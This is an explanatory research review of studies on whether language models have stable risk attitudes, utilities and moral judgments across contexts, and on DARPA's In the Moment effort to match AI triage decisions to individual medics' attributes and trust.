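The design of the drone task may partly explain the exception. The task measures caution by how often the drone moves up or down instead of right, towards the goal. But the wind pushes the drone left or right, so moving up or down doesn't counteract it and may only mean that a wall was in the way. The danger ratings also came after the flight, when the outcome was known. Grok 4 was erratic in triage too, making its most common decision at similar danger ratings only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 91 percent for every other model.

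The six models' risk attitudes covered only a narrow part of the human range, so a developer choosing among them would struggle to find a match for someone very bold or very cautious. Sun and colleagues think that training on human feedback moves models towards an average attitude, but they didn't test this.

All 100 people completed all three tasks, but the paper doesn't report whether they kept their rank order from one task to the next, so it can't show whether models are more stable than people. A fair comparison would have to allow for the difference in noise, because each model's rank comes from 100 trials per task, which average out much more noise than a person's 15-minute session does. The data are public, so other researchers could make this comparison.

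*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) compared twelve models on a single task, choosing between portfolios with stated returns and volatilities. All twelve were risk averse, but the highest estimate of risk aversion was nearly four times the lowest. Suppose one portfolio returns 5 percent on average with a standard deviation of 10 percent, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 30 percent. According to the fitted formula, the least risk-averse model, Qwen 3 (8B), would choose the second portfolio, and the most risk-averse, Ministral 3 (8B), would choose the first.

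The models ranked portfolios consistently. But adding a third portfolio that was plainly worse, which should have made no difference, often changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. This would usually change the model's choice only if it had been nearly indifferent between them.

### Coherent utilities

The best-known case for stable values in language models is about trade-offs. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and then estimated a utility for every outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a spread of σ, and the chance of choosing x over y is

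P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x is one unit better than y and both have a spread of 0.7, the model chooses x about 84 percent of the time.

The larger the language model, the better a single set of utilities explained its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples were circular, meaning the model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

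Mazeika and colleagues found exchange rates between goods by varying the quantity N of each good and fitting the utility curve U(N) = a × ln N + b. On the curves fitted for GPT-4o, one life in Japan had about the same utility as ten in the United States. They conclude that value systems have emerged in the language models they tested.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94.4 percent of its other choices on average, but those choices involved the same kind of pairs in the same format. The paper reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour elsewhere.

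### The same choices in five kinds of writing

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such utilities stay the same when a model's task changes. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models chose between outcomes while working on a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script, and in a neutral context with only the question. They made more than 1.2 million paired choices in total, about half of them in a separate experiment on countries.

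The broad order of the 50 outcomes barely changed, and rankings from different contexts correlated at 0.96 on average. But the list ran from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, which any sensible ranking would put far apart. The order of more similar outcomes changed more. About 61 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts.

Exchange rates between outcomes changed more. Each rate is one outcome's utility divided by another's, with the utility of "no change" set to zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. The median was 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B, the steadiest model, and 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the least steady. For pairs comparing human lives with large sums of money, the median was 1.89. Claude ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven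 world regions in school essays, two in video scripts, and none in the other contexts.

In the country experiment, changing the writing task affected Llama 3.3 70B's preferences more often than paraphrasing the question or changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The preferences differed significantly in 37 percent of comparisons between writing tasks. The figure was 10 percent for paraphrases and 5 percent for temperature changes.

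Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities they measured in models survived translation, rewording and the addition of unrelated text, but they didn't vary the task. These utilities are therefore a good summary of how a model answers bare questions, but may be a poor one of how it trades lives for money while writing an essay. The bare question isn't neutral either, since in the country experiment it shifted all five models towards favouring richer countries, compared with their own averages across contexts.

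The figure of 2.47 needs careful interpretation. A ratio of utilities equals a number of lives per life only if utility is proportional to the number of lives, but in *Utility Engineering* utility rises more slowly as the number of lives grows. Ratios also become very large when the denominator is close to zero, which probably explains why one pair in twenty shifted more than 150-fold for Mistral Small 4. The median is less affected by such cases.

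When a model writes a Reddit post, it may also be predicting what the user wants the post to argue, with no change in its own preferences. Trhlik and colleagues do not establish whether this happens. The result is the same either way for a developer whose system acts on the model's answers.

### Why the order can hold while the rates change

Exchange rates can be much more sensitive to context than rankings are. Suppose a model's curves for lives in two countries both have a = 0.5, and the first country's b is higher by 1.15. One life in the first country is worth e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten, lives in the second. If a new context narrows the gap in b to 0.8, the rate falls to about five. The first country still ranks higher, so the change wouldn't affect a rank correlation.

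Studies of travel choices report a similar pattern. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests models as booking agents, found that prompt format changed how sharply models chose and the dollar values their choices implied, but not the direction of their preferences. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), the amounts models would implicitly pay depended on paraphrasing, the order of the options, the currency and the sampling temperature.

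The conflicting conclusions are largely about different properties. Sun and colleagues call a risk attitude stable when models keep the same ranking relative to one another. *Utility Engineering* calls preferences coherent when one set of utilities fits a model's answers to one kind of question. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* requires the size of a trade-off to stay the same when the task changes. One model could pass the first two tests and fail the third.

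A proxy needs to pass the third test. Suppose a developer matches a system to Dana, who would pay up to $40 extra for a hotel room with a view. If the system's exchange rate between money and a view rose by a factor of 2.47 in another context, it would pay up to about $99. It would still prefer a view to no view, as Dana does, but it would often spend more than she would.

### Stated values and actual choices

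*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well developers can learn a system's values by asking it, which could save them a lot of testing. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered a questionnaire on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. The models then chose what to do in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts, where each option reflected a different value. Forty-seven people answered the same questionnaire, and each also answered about 107 of the scenario questions.

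Values in the questionnaire and in the choices correlated at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. This difference doesn't show that people are more consistent, because each correlation compares average scores on only ten values, and with so few, any correlation below about 0.63 could be due to chance. The human figure also describes the group's average, so it doesn't show how closely any one person's choices follow their stated values.

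The choices may also reflect more than values. On average, people and models favoured almost the same values in the scenarios, with a correlation of 0.99. That could happen if the actions written to express kindness were better advice than those written to express power.

The choices of any two models correlated at 0.99 or higher, while correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of the variation among people is noise, because they gave the same answer to a repeated scenario only 69 percent of the time. But *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) also found similar preferences among 20 models from ten providers, in a study where the models had to carry out the tasks they chose. A developer looking for a model that matches an unusual person may therefore gain little from trying more models.

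The gap between a model's stated and actual preferences also depends on which answers researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models and found that the gap changed when the models could give a neutral answer, such as "it depends", instead of having to pick a side.

Asking a model for its reasons is not much more reliable than asking for its values. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had versions of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 choose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each described by four attributes. A simple formula fitted to a model's earlier choices predicted 80 percent of its new ones. But when the model named the most important attribute, it matched the one the formula identified only 61 percent of the time. A developer who relied on the stated reason would often test the wrong attribute.

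### Moral judgments in changed circumstances

A change in a model's answer isn't always a fault, since people also respond to circumstances. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as whether to kill a gang's leader to save hostages. They changed one thing at a time, by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of the decision-maker's family.

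Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. The size of the shift didn't depend on how often a model broke rules in the original dilemmas, so the models' ranking by how often they broke rules stayed roughly the same.

In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, answers shifted in the same direction as the models' did, but people responded most, by about 12 points, when the victims were close to them, while most models responded most to the benefits. Models that agreed with people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift as people did. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey on 65 percent of the originals and OpenHermes 2.5, an older open model, on 35 percent, yet OpenHermes's shifts were closer to people's for two of the three kinds of change. These comparisons are rough because there were so few dilemmas, but they show how a system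 could match Dana on every question a developer asked and then disagree with her when a relative was involved.

### Prices that contradict trade-offs

A developer who wants a proxy for Dana might describe her tastes to a model and ask it to apply them. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a model's answers are consistent with one another.

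Suppose a model estimates that Dana would pay up to $500 for a flight that costs $400, and up to $450 for another that costs $380. The first flight leaves her $100 better off and the second $70, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally good. If the developer then asks how much the second price would have to change to make the flights equally good, and the model answers that it could rise by $20, that answer favors the second flight even though the model's estimates favor the first.

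The researchers put both kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotels to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.6 27B. No single set of values could explain all of any model's answers. Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different results in 42 to 88 percent of comparisons and clearly favoured opposite options in 2 to 13 percent. The best-fitting values still differed from the answers by 2 to 6 percent of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45 percent for hotels.

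Qwen had the fewest significant contradictions but the largest errors on hotels. Its answers probably varied so much between attempts that contradictions were harder to detect, so a low count alone does not show that a model is consistent.

The prices people put on options also contradict their choices, as the experiments on preference reversal found. Ford and colleagues had no human data, so they can't say whether models are less consistent than people. But a proxy adds its own contradictions to Dana's, and nothing in these results suggests that they would cancel each other out.

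### New versions

Developers have released newer models since these tests, but newer models are not necessarily steadier. Coherence rose with size in *Utility Engineering*, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed the most between writing tasks, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave prices that contradicted their trade-offs. A new version can also have a different attitude to risk. Buchanan and Foster estimated that Google's Gemma 4 (31B) was about half as risk averse as Gemma 2 (9B), although the two also differ in size. A developer who had matched Dana to one version would have to test the match again before switching to the next.

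## Systems set to match a decision-maker's attributes

Those tests used models as their developers released them. Through a programme called In the Moment, the US military research agency DARPA is trying to get models to decide as particular medics would in battlefield triage. Other researchers have trained models to follow a chosen attitude to risk.

A system set to match a person's attributes can succeed in three ways: it can make choices that fit those attributes, win the person's trust, and keep matching them in a new context. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

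### The idea behind In the Moment

DARPA (2022) announced the programme with the example of two experienced military leaders who face the same scenario and choose different tactics. Developers can't train a system to give the correct answer in such cases, because there often isn't one. According to DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions*, the programme's hypothesis is that people will be more willing to trust AI with these decisions if it can be set to decide as they would. Trust here mostly means delegating the decision.

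The programme describes people by their "key decision-maker attributes", tendencies distinct from skill that shape how they make hard choices. A medic's attributes might include how closely they follow rules or how much uncertainty they accept.

### One triage scenario

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, published a dataset of 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes:

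- protocol focus, or sticking to the rules (3 scenarios)
- fairness, or treating people alike whoever they are (6)
- risk aversion (8)
- continuing care, or staying with current patients (12)
- moral desert, or favouring patients who behaved well (12)
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good overall (21)

Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios. Each scientist labelled the answers to their own scenarios as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. The labels therefore reflect what researchers think a risk-averse medic would do, which may differ from what risk-averse medics actually do.

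In one of the risk-aversion scenarios, six casualties arrive at a field hospital where a medic has one inexperienced helper. The medic can treat three patients alone, giving them a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the helper, with a low chance. Alternatively, the two can treat all six together, giving each patient a moderate chance. The dataset labels splitting the patients as high risk aversion and working together as low.

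Hu and colleagues define risk aversion as a preference for outcomes that vary less, even if the average outcome is somewhat worse. The scenario doesn't give numerical chances of survival, so to check the label against this definition we assume 80 percent for high, 50 percent for moderate and 20 percent for low. Both plans then save three people on average. If the patients' fates are independent, the chance that all six die is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 percent, when the medic and helper work together, and 0.2³ × 0.8³, or about 0.4 percent, when they split the patients. Splitting also makes it less likely that all six live, so its outcomes vary less and the label fits.

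But if "moderate" means 60 percent, working together saves 3.6 people on average, and a medic who mildly dislikes risk might prefer it. The choice then depends partly on how the medic interprets "moderate". A medic who wants every patient to have an equal chance would also choose to work together, however much they dislike risk.

When Hu and colleagues told the language model Llama 2 13B to be highly risk averse, it split the six patients, which was the correct answer. It explained that treating them all together would probably lower the overall survival rate. That would also be a good reason for a risk-neutral medic to split them, but the scoring covers only the choice, not the reasoning.

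### Setting a system to a target

Hu and colleagues set their models with a prompt that defines an attribute and describes how someone high or low on it behaves. They also tried asking each question five times with the prompt for the target and five times with the prompt for its opposite, then subtracting each option's second vote count from its first. This removes some of the model's built-in bias toward one option. Suppose the target is high risk aversion and the options are to split the patients or work together. If the model chooses splitting four times out of five with the "high" prompt and three times out of five with the "low" one, splitting scores 4 − 3 = 1 and working together scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the system chooses splitting.

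With both techniques, Llama 2 13B's average accuracy across the six attributes rose from 49 to 83 percent for high targets and from 51 to 86 percent for low ones. The voting didn't help with high risk aversion, though eight scenarios are too few to say much about one attribute.

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, prompted newer models with the same scenarios, without the voting. A model that picks the same option for both targets is right for only one of them, so it scores 50 percent.

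| Model | Accuracy on risk aversion | Average over six attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.5% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.5% | 75.3% |

Three of the models have almost the same average score but differ by up to 31 points on risk aversion. A developer who chose among them by average could pick one that barely responds to the attribute that matters. The differences are less certain than they look, because each risk aversion score is based on only 16 decisions (eight scenarios with two targets each). Qwen got 14 right and Mistral got 9.

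A target that is only "high" or "low" can't distinguish a fairly cautious medic from an extremely cautious one. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses targets between 0 and 1. The language model scores every option on every attribute, using five similar, already scored examples as a guide. A formula, rather than the model, then picks the option whose scores are closest to the target.

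Suppose Dana works as a medic, and her target is 0.7 for risk aversion and 0.6 for fairness. The model scores splitting the patients at 0.8 for risk aversion and 0.3 for fairness, and working together at 0.2 and 0.9. The distances from her target are

- splitting: √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32
- working together: √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.58

so the system splits the patients. If her fairness target were 0.9, the distances would be 0.61 and 0.50, and the system would have them work together.

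The formula counts a gap of 0.1 in fairness the same as a gap of 0.1 in risk aversion. This sets an exchange rate between the two values, and nobody has asked Dana whether it matches her own. Adams and colleagues point out that a developer could weight the attributes differently for each user. The developer would then also have to measure the weights, and people's exchange rates tend to depend on how researchers ask about them.

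Adams and colleagues at Kitware, a software company in the programme, tested the method on moral questions and on ratings of chatbot answers. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes using the same approach for triage.

### Scoring the match

To match an AI system to a real medic, researchers first have to measure the medic's attributes. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes how another contractor, SoarTech, does this. The medic answers a series of "probes", each posing a difficult choice, such as which of two casualties to treat first. Each answer gets a score on the attribute being measured. The researchers smooth the scores into a probability distribution, do the same for the AI system, and compare the two distributions.

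They compare them using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap:

divergence = H(mixture) − ½ H(person) − ½ H(system), with H = −Σ p log₂ p

H measures how spread out a distribution is, and the mixture is the average of the two distributions. Ignoring smoothing, suppose each probe has one option that saves more lives and one that doesn't, and Dana picks the first in 8 of 10 probes. A system that picks it in 6 of 10 diverges from her by about 0.03, and one that picks it in 2 of 10 diverges by about 0.28.

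A system can get a perfect score and still make different decisions from Dana's. If it also saves more lives in 8 of the 10 probes, but its two exceptions are different from hers, the divergence is 0 even though they disagree on four probes. If she made both her exceptions to save children, for example, the score would not reflect that priority.

Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per scenario, but their first full test of trust used about 12 per attribute, and a later test used scenarios with six probes each. Fitting a smooth curve to a few answers adds no information about the person.

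Their approach assumes that an attribute stays the same when circumstances change. They give the example of a medic who first treats the patients most likely to survive and later turns to the most critical ones. On their account, the medic still wants to save as many lives as possible but acts on that wish differently. That may be right in this case, but if researchers can explain every change in behaviour this way, nothing a medic does could count as evidence that the attribute had changed.

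### From risk aversion to narrower attributes

The programme has repeatedly changed what it measures. SoarTech's early studies used attributes such as willingness to deny care, orthodoxy and sacred values, and its later ones used the number of lives saved and the survivors' quality of life. The latest American results, from McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, use four attributes:

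- merit focus: how far a medic gives priority according to patients' moral responsibility for what happened
- affiliation focus: how far a medic favours patients from their own military unit
- personal safety: how far a medic puts their own safety first
- search or stay: how far a medic looks for more casualties instead of treating the current ones

Risk aversion is no longer on the list, and McVay and colleagues don't explain why. But a 2025 call for research, DARPA's *SBIR*, still gives risk seeking versus risk aversion as an example of an attribute. DARPA told applicants that there is no fixed set of attributes, and that it wants ones that generalise and predict trust.

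A likely reason for the change is that narrow attributes are easier to measure. Anyone can tell which of two casualties belongs to the medic's own unit, but the label in the field hospital scenario depended on odds that the scenario left vague. Hu and colleagues also found that risk aversion was one of the harder attributes to set a model to. Cohn and colleagues had a related problem with people, who often found the scenarios too unclear to apply their usual strategy, so the researchers added estimates of how badly each patient was hurt.

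The drawback is that a narrow attribute helps predict fewer decisions. If we know how strongly Dana favours her own unit, we can predict some of her triage choices, but probably not how she would invest money or defend a computer network. Personal safety is the closest of the four attributes to risk aversion, but it concerns danger to the medic. A medic who takes risks with their own life may take few risks with a patient's.

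### Whether people trust a matched system

McVay and colleagues report that systems set to a target came significantly closer to it than unadjusted ones on all four attributes. They found the same when the target combined all four, using values from real participants, and the result held for different language models. So the systems can match their targets, at least in scenarios written to test those attributes.

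To test trust, the researchers recruited 75 military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and reported results for 64. They measured each person's attributes and then showed them the decisions of several systems, including one set to the available target closest to those attributes, one set to the furthest target, and an unadjusted baseline. People tended to trust a system more when its decisions were closer to their own, with a correlation of 0.22 when the systems matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several.

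With a correlation of 0.22, the better-aligned of two randomly chosen systems gets the higher trust rating about 57 percent of the time. Including the worst available match tends to raise the correlation, because it makes alignment vary more than it would among ordinary systems.

The other main result seems much stronger: when participants had to delegate to either the aligned system or the baseline, they chose the aligned one 85 percent of the time. Kitware gives 85 percent as the goal for the programme's second phase, up from 60 percent.

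The two results are compatible. Trust ratings vary for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as some people rating everything highly, and a direct choice between two systems removes that variation. A forced choice also records which system a person prefers but not by how much, so a system that everyone trusted slightly more would be chosen every time. Participants might also have preferred the aligned system because it was better in ways that any medic would notice. That can't be the whole explanation, because each additional unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.75. A choice between a system matched to Dana and one matched to another medic would test this better.

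Earlier studies had mixed results. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between alignment and trust among 32 medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics. After they revised the scenarios, alignment predicted trust and delegation for decisions about the number of lives saved but not for those about quality of life. They then rescored people's attributes in the same data using a new method based on the answers of a reference group, and alignment predicted trust for both. Because they devised this method after the old one had found no link for quality of life, that result needs repeating with new participants.

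People may also trust a decision-maker simply because it agrees with them. In *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) tested 263 civilians who had no medical training and did not measure their attributes. Participants made a triage decision and then saw a simulated decision-maker make the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. Agreement correlated with trust at 0.15 among the 218 people recruited through Reddit and 0.22 among the 45 from a paid survey site. Both figures are close to those for the military medics, so measuring attributes may matter mainly because it helps a system make choices that people agree with.

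In SoarTech's studies, participants didn't know whether a decision-maker was human or AI. British researchers took a similar approach when they used the programme's tools in an October 2025 trial. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, a March 2026 announcement from the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, says that participants learned only afterwards that they had been assessing AI, but it gives no results. Concealing the AI is a good way to isolate the effect of decision style, but people might delegate less when they know they are delegating to an AI.

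Trust in a matched system isn't always deserved. Turek (2024) writes in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* that the alignment score is meant to help establish "appropriate trust". But a medic who habitually underestimates one type of injury may well trust a system that underestimates it too.

### Beyond the test scenarios

None of this shows whether a match holds when the context changes. McVay and colleagues made one relevant comparison in people, testing whether the attributes measured in the standard assessment predicted participants' behavior in a less constrained virtual-reality exercise. They report effects on the order in which participants treated casualties, whom they evacuated, how they tagged patients, how they responded to threats, and a measure of proximity.

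This is better evidence than another written test would be, because people had more freedom to choose what to do. But McVay and colleagues don't give the size of any of these effects. If all 64 people took part, a single correlation of only about 0.25 would be statistically significant, and that is hardly stronger than the correlation between alignment and trust.

The comparison is also limited to triage, so it covers a more realistic situation but not a different domain. It relates people's answers to their own behaviour, so it doesn't test whether a system matched to those people would carry over as well.

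DARPA eventually wants a theory that predicts decisions and delegation across domains. McVay and colleagues list cyber defence as a future direction, and Kitware has started work on it. Decisions in cyber defence involve trade-offs between keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. It isn't obvious what merit or affiliation would mean there, so researchers may have to measure new attributes. They would then be matching people afresh rather than testing whether the old match carried over.

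### Training a model on lotteries

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), working outside the programme, tested transfer more directly in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*. They picked a target utility function, used it to choose between pairs of lotteries, and tried to make six small language models choose the same way.

Three of their targets use the family of curves with the adjustable number φ, set to 1, 0.71 and −5. On those curves, a coin flip for $100 or $200 is worth $141, $144 and $179 respectively, so the last target strongly prefers risk. Two more targets use the exponential curve from the deductible example, and the sixth uses prospect theory.

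Wang and colleagues put up to 40 of the target's choices in the prompt, but the models' accuracy on new lotteries didn't improve. Telling a model to be bold or careful did change its answers to a financial questionnaire. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 23 with a neutral prompt, 45 with an aggressive one and 16 with a cautious one. Prompts could push a model in the right direction without setting it to a particular level of risk aversion. A triage test with only high and low targets can't show whether a model matches a particular level.

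Fine-tuning was more successful. The best method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the target's choice more likely and the rejected one less likely. The table shows the six models' average accuracy on new lotteries. The "best possible" figures are the accuracy of the target function itself, which is below 100 percent because its choices are partly random.

| Target | Two options | Best possible | Four options | Best possible |
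|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ = 1 | 89.7% | 94.3% | 76.7% | 86.2% |
| φ = 0.71 | 90.5% | 96.8% | 78.9% | 92.3% |
| φ = −5 (risk seeking) | 96.6% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 99.6% |
| Exponential, weaker aversion | 91.9% | 98.7% | 82.9% | 96.0% |
| Exponential, stronger aversion | 88.8% | 98.6% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Prospect theory | 88.6% | 94.7% | 74.7% | 83.9% |

The models scored 3 to 10 points below the best possible score with two options and 9 to 17 points below it with four, though their four-option scores were still far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Even a modest change in question format therefore weakened the match. The risk-seeking target had the smallest shortfall with two options and the largest with four, so good performance in the first format didn't predict good performance in the second.

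High accuracy also doesn't prove that a model learned its exact target. The targets φ = 1 and φ = 0.71 differ by only $3 on the coin flip and would lead to the same choice between most pairs of lotteries, so a model trained on one could score well on the other.

Wang and colleagues then gave models trained on the φ targets the DOSPERT questionnaire. The models' answers differed most on financial risks, where the model trained to seek risk gave the boldest answers. They differed much less on health, ethical, recreational and social risks. Wang and colleagues think this is because the training consisted mostly of financial lotteries.

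The risk-seeking model also rated activities as less dangerous than the other models did. This side effect is strange because lotteries with stated odds contain no information about how dangerous anything is. Suppose Dana rides a motorcycle and knows exactly how dangerous it is. A proxy that chose to ride because it underrated the danger would match her choice, but it would give her bad information if she asked about the risk, and it might change its choice after seeing accident statistics that she already knows.

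### How much transfer is right

In the averages that Shou and Olney collected, people's own financial scores on DOSPERT were only weakly related to their scores in the other domains. The small changes outside finance may therefore not be a failure, although they would look like one if a risk preference were supposed to be general.

If all we know about someone is that they are two standard deviations bolder than average about money, the best guess from those averages is that they are about 0.6 standard deviations bolder about health and recreation, and less than 0.4 bolder in social matters. A model that became equally bold about everything would greatly exaggerate the link between domains, and one that changed only its financial answers would leave it out. Wang and colleagues found smaller changes, which might be roughly the right size, but they didn't compare them with human data.

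An amount of transfer that is right on average can be wrong for an individual. Suppose Dana is cautious about money but not about motorcycles. Training a model on her choices about money would make it more cautious about money but leave most of its answers about motorcycles unchanged. Those answers come from the model's original training, so they would match hers only by luck. More transfer would make her proxy worse, because her caution about money would spread to motorcycles. If Carlos is careful about everything, more transfer would make his proxy better. Dana and Carlos could make identical lottery choices, so the developer would have to ask both of them about motorcycles to know how much transfer each proxy needs.
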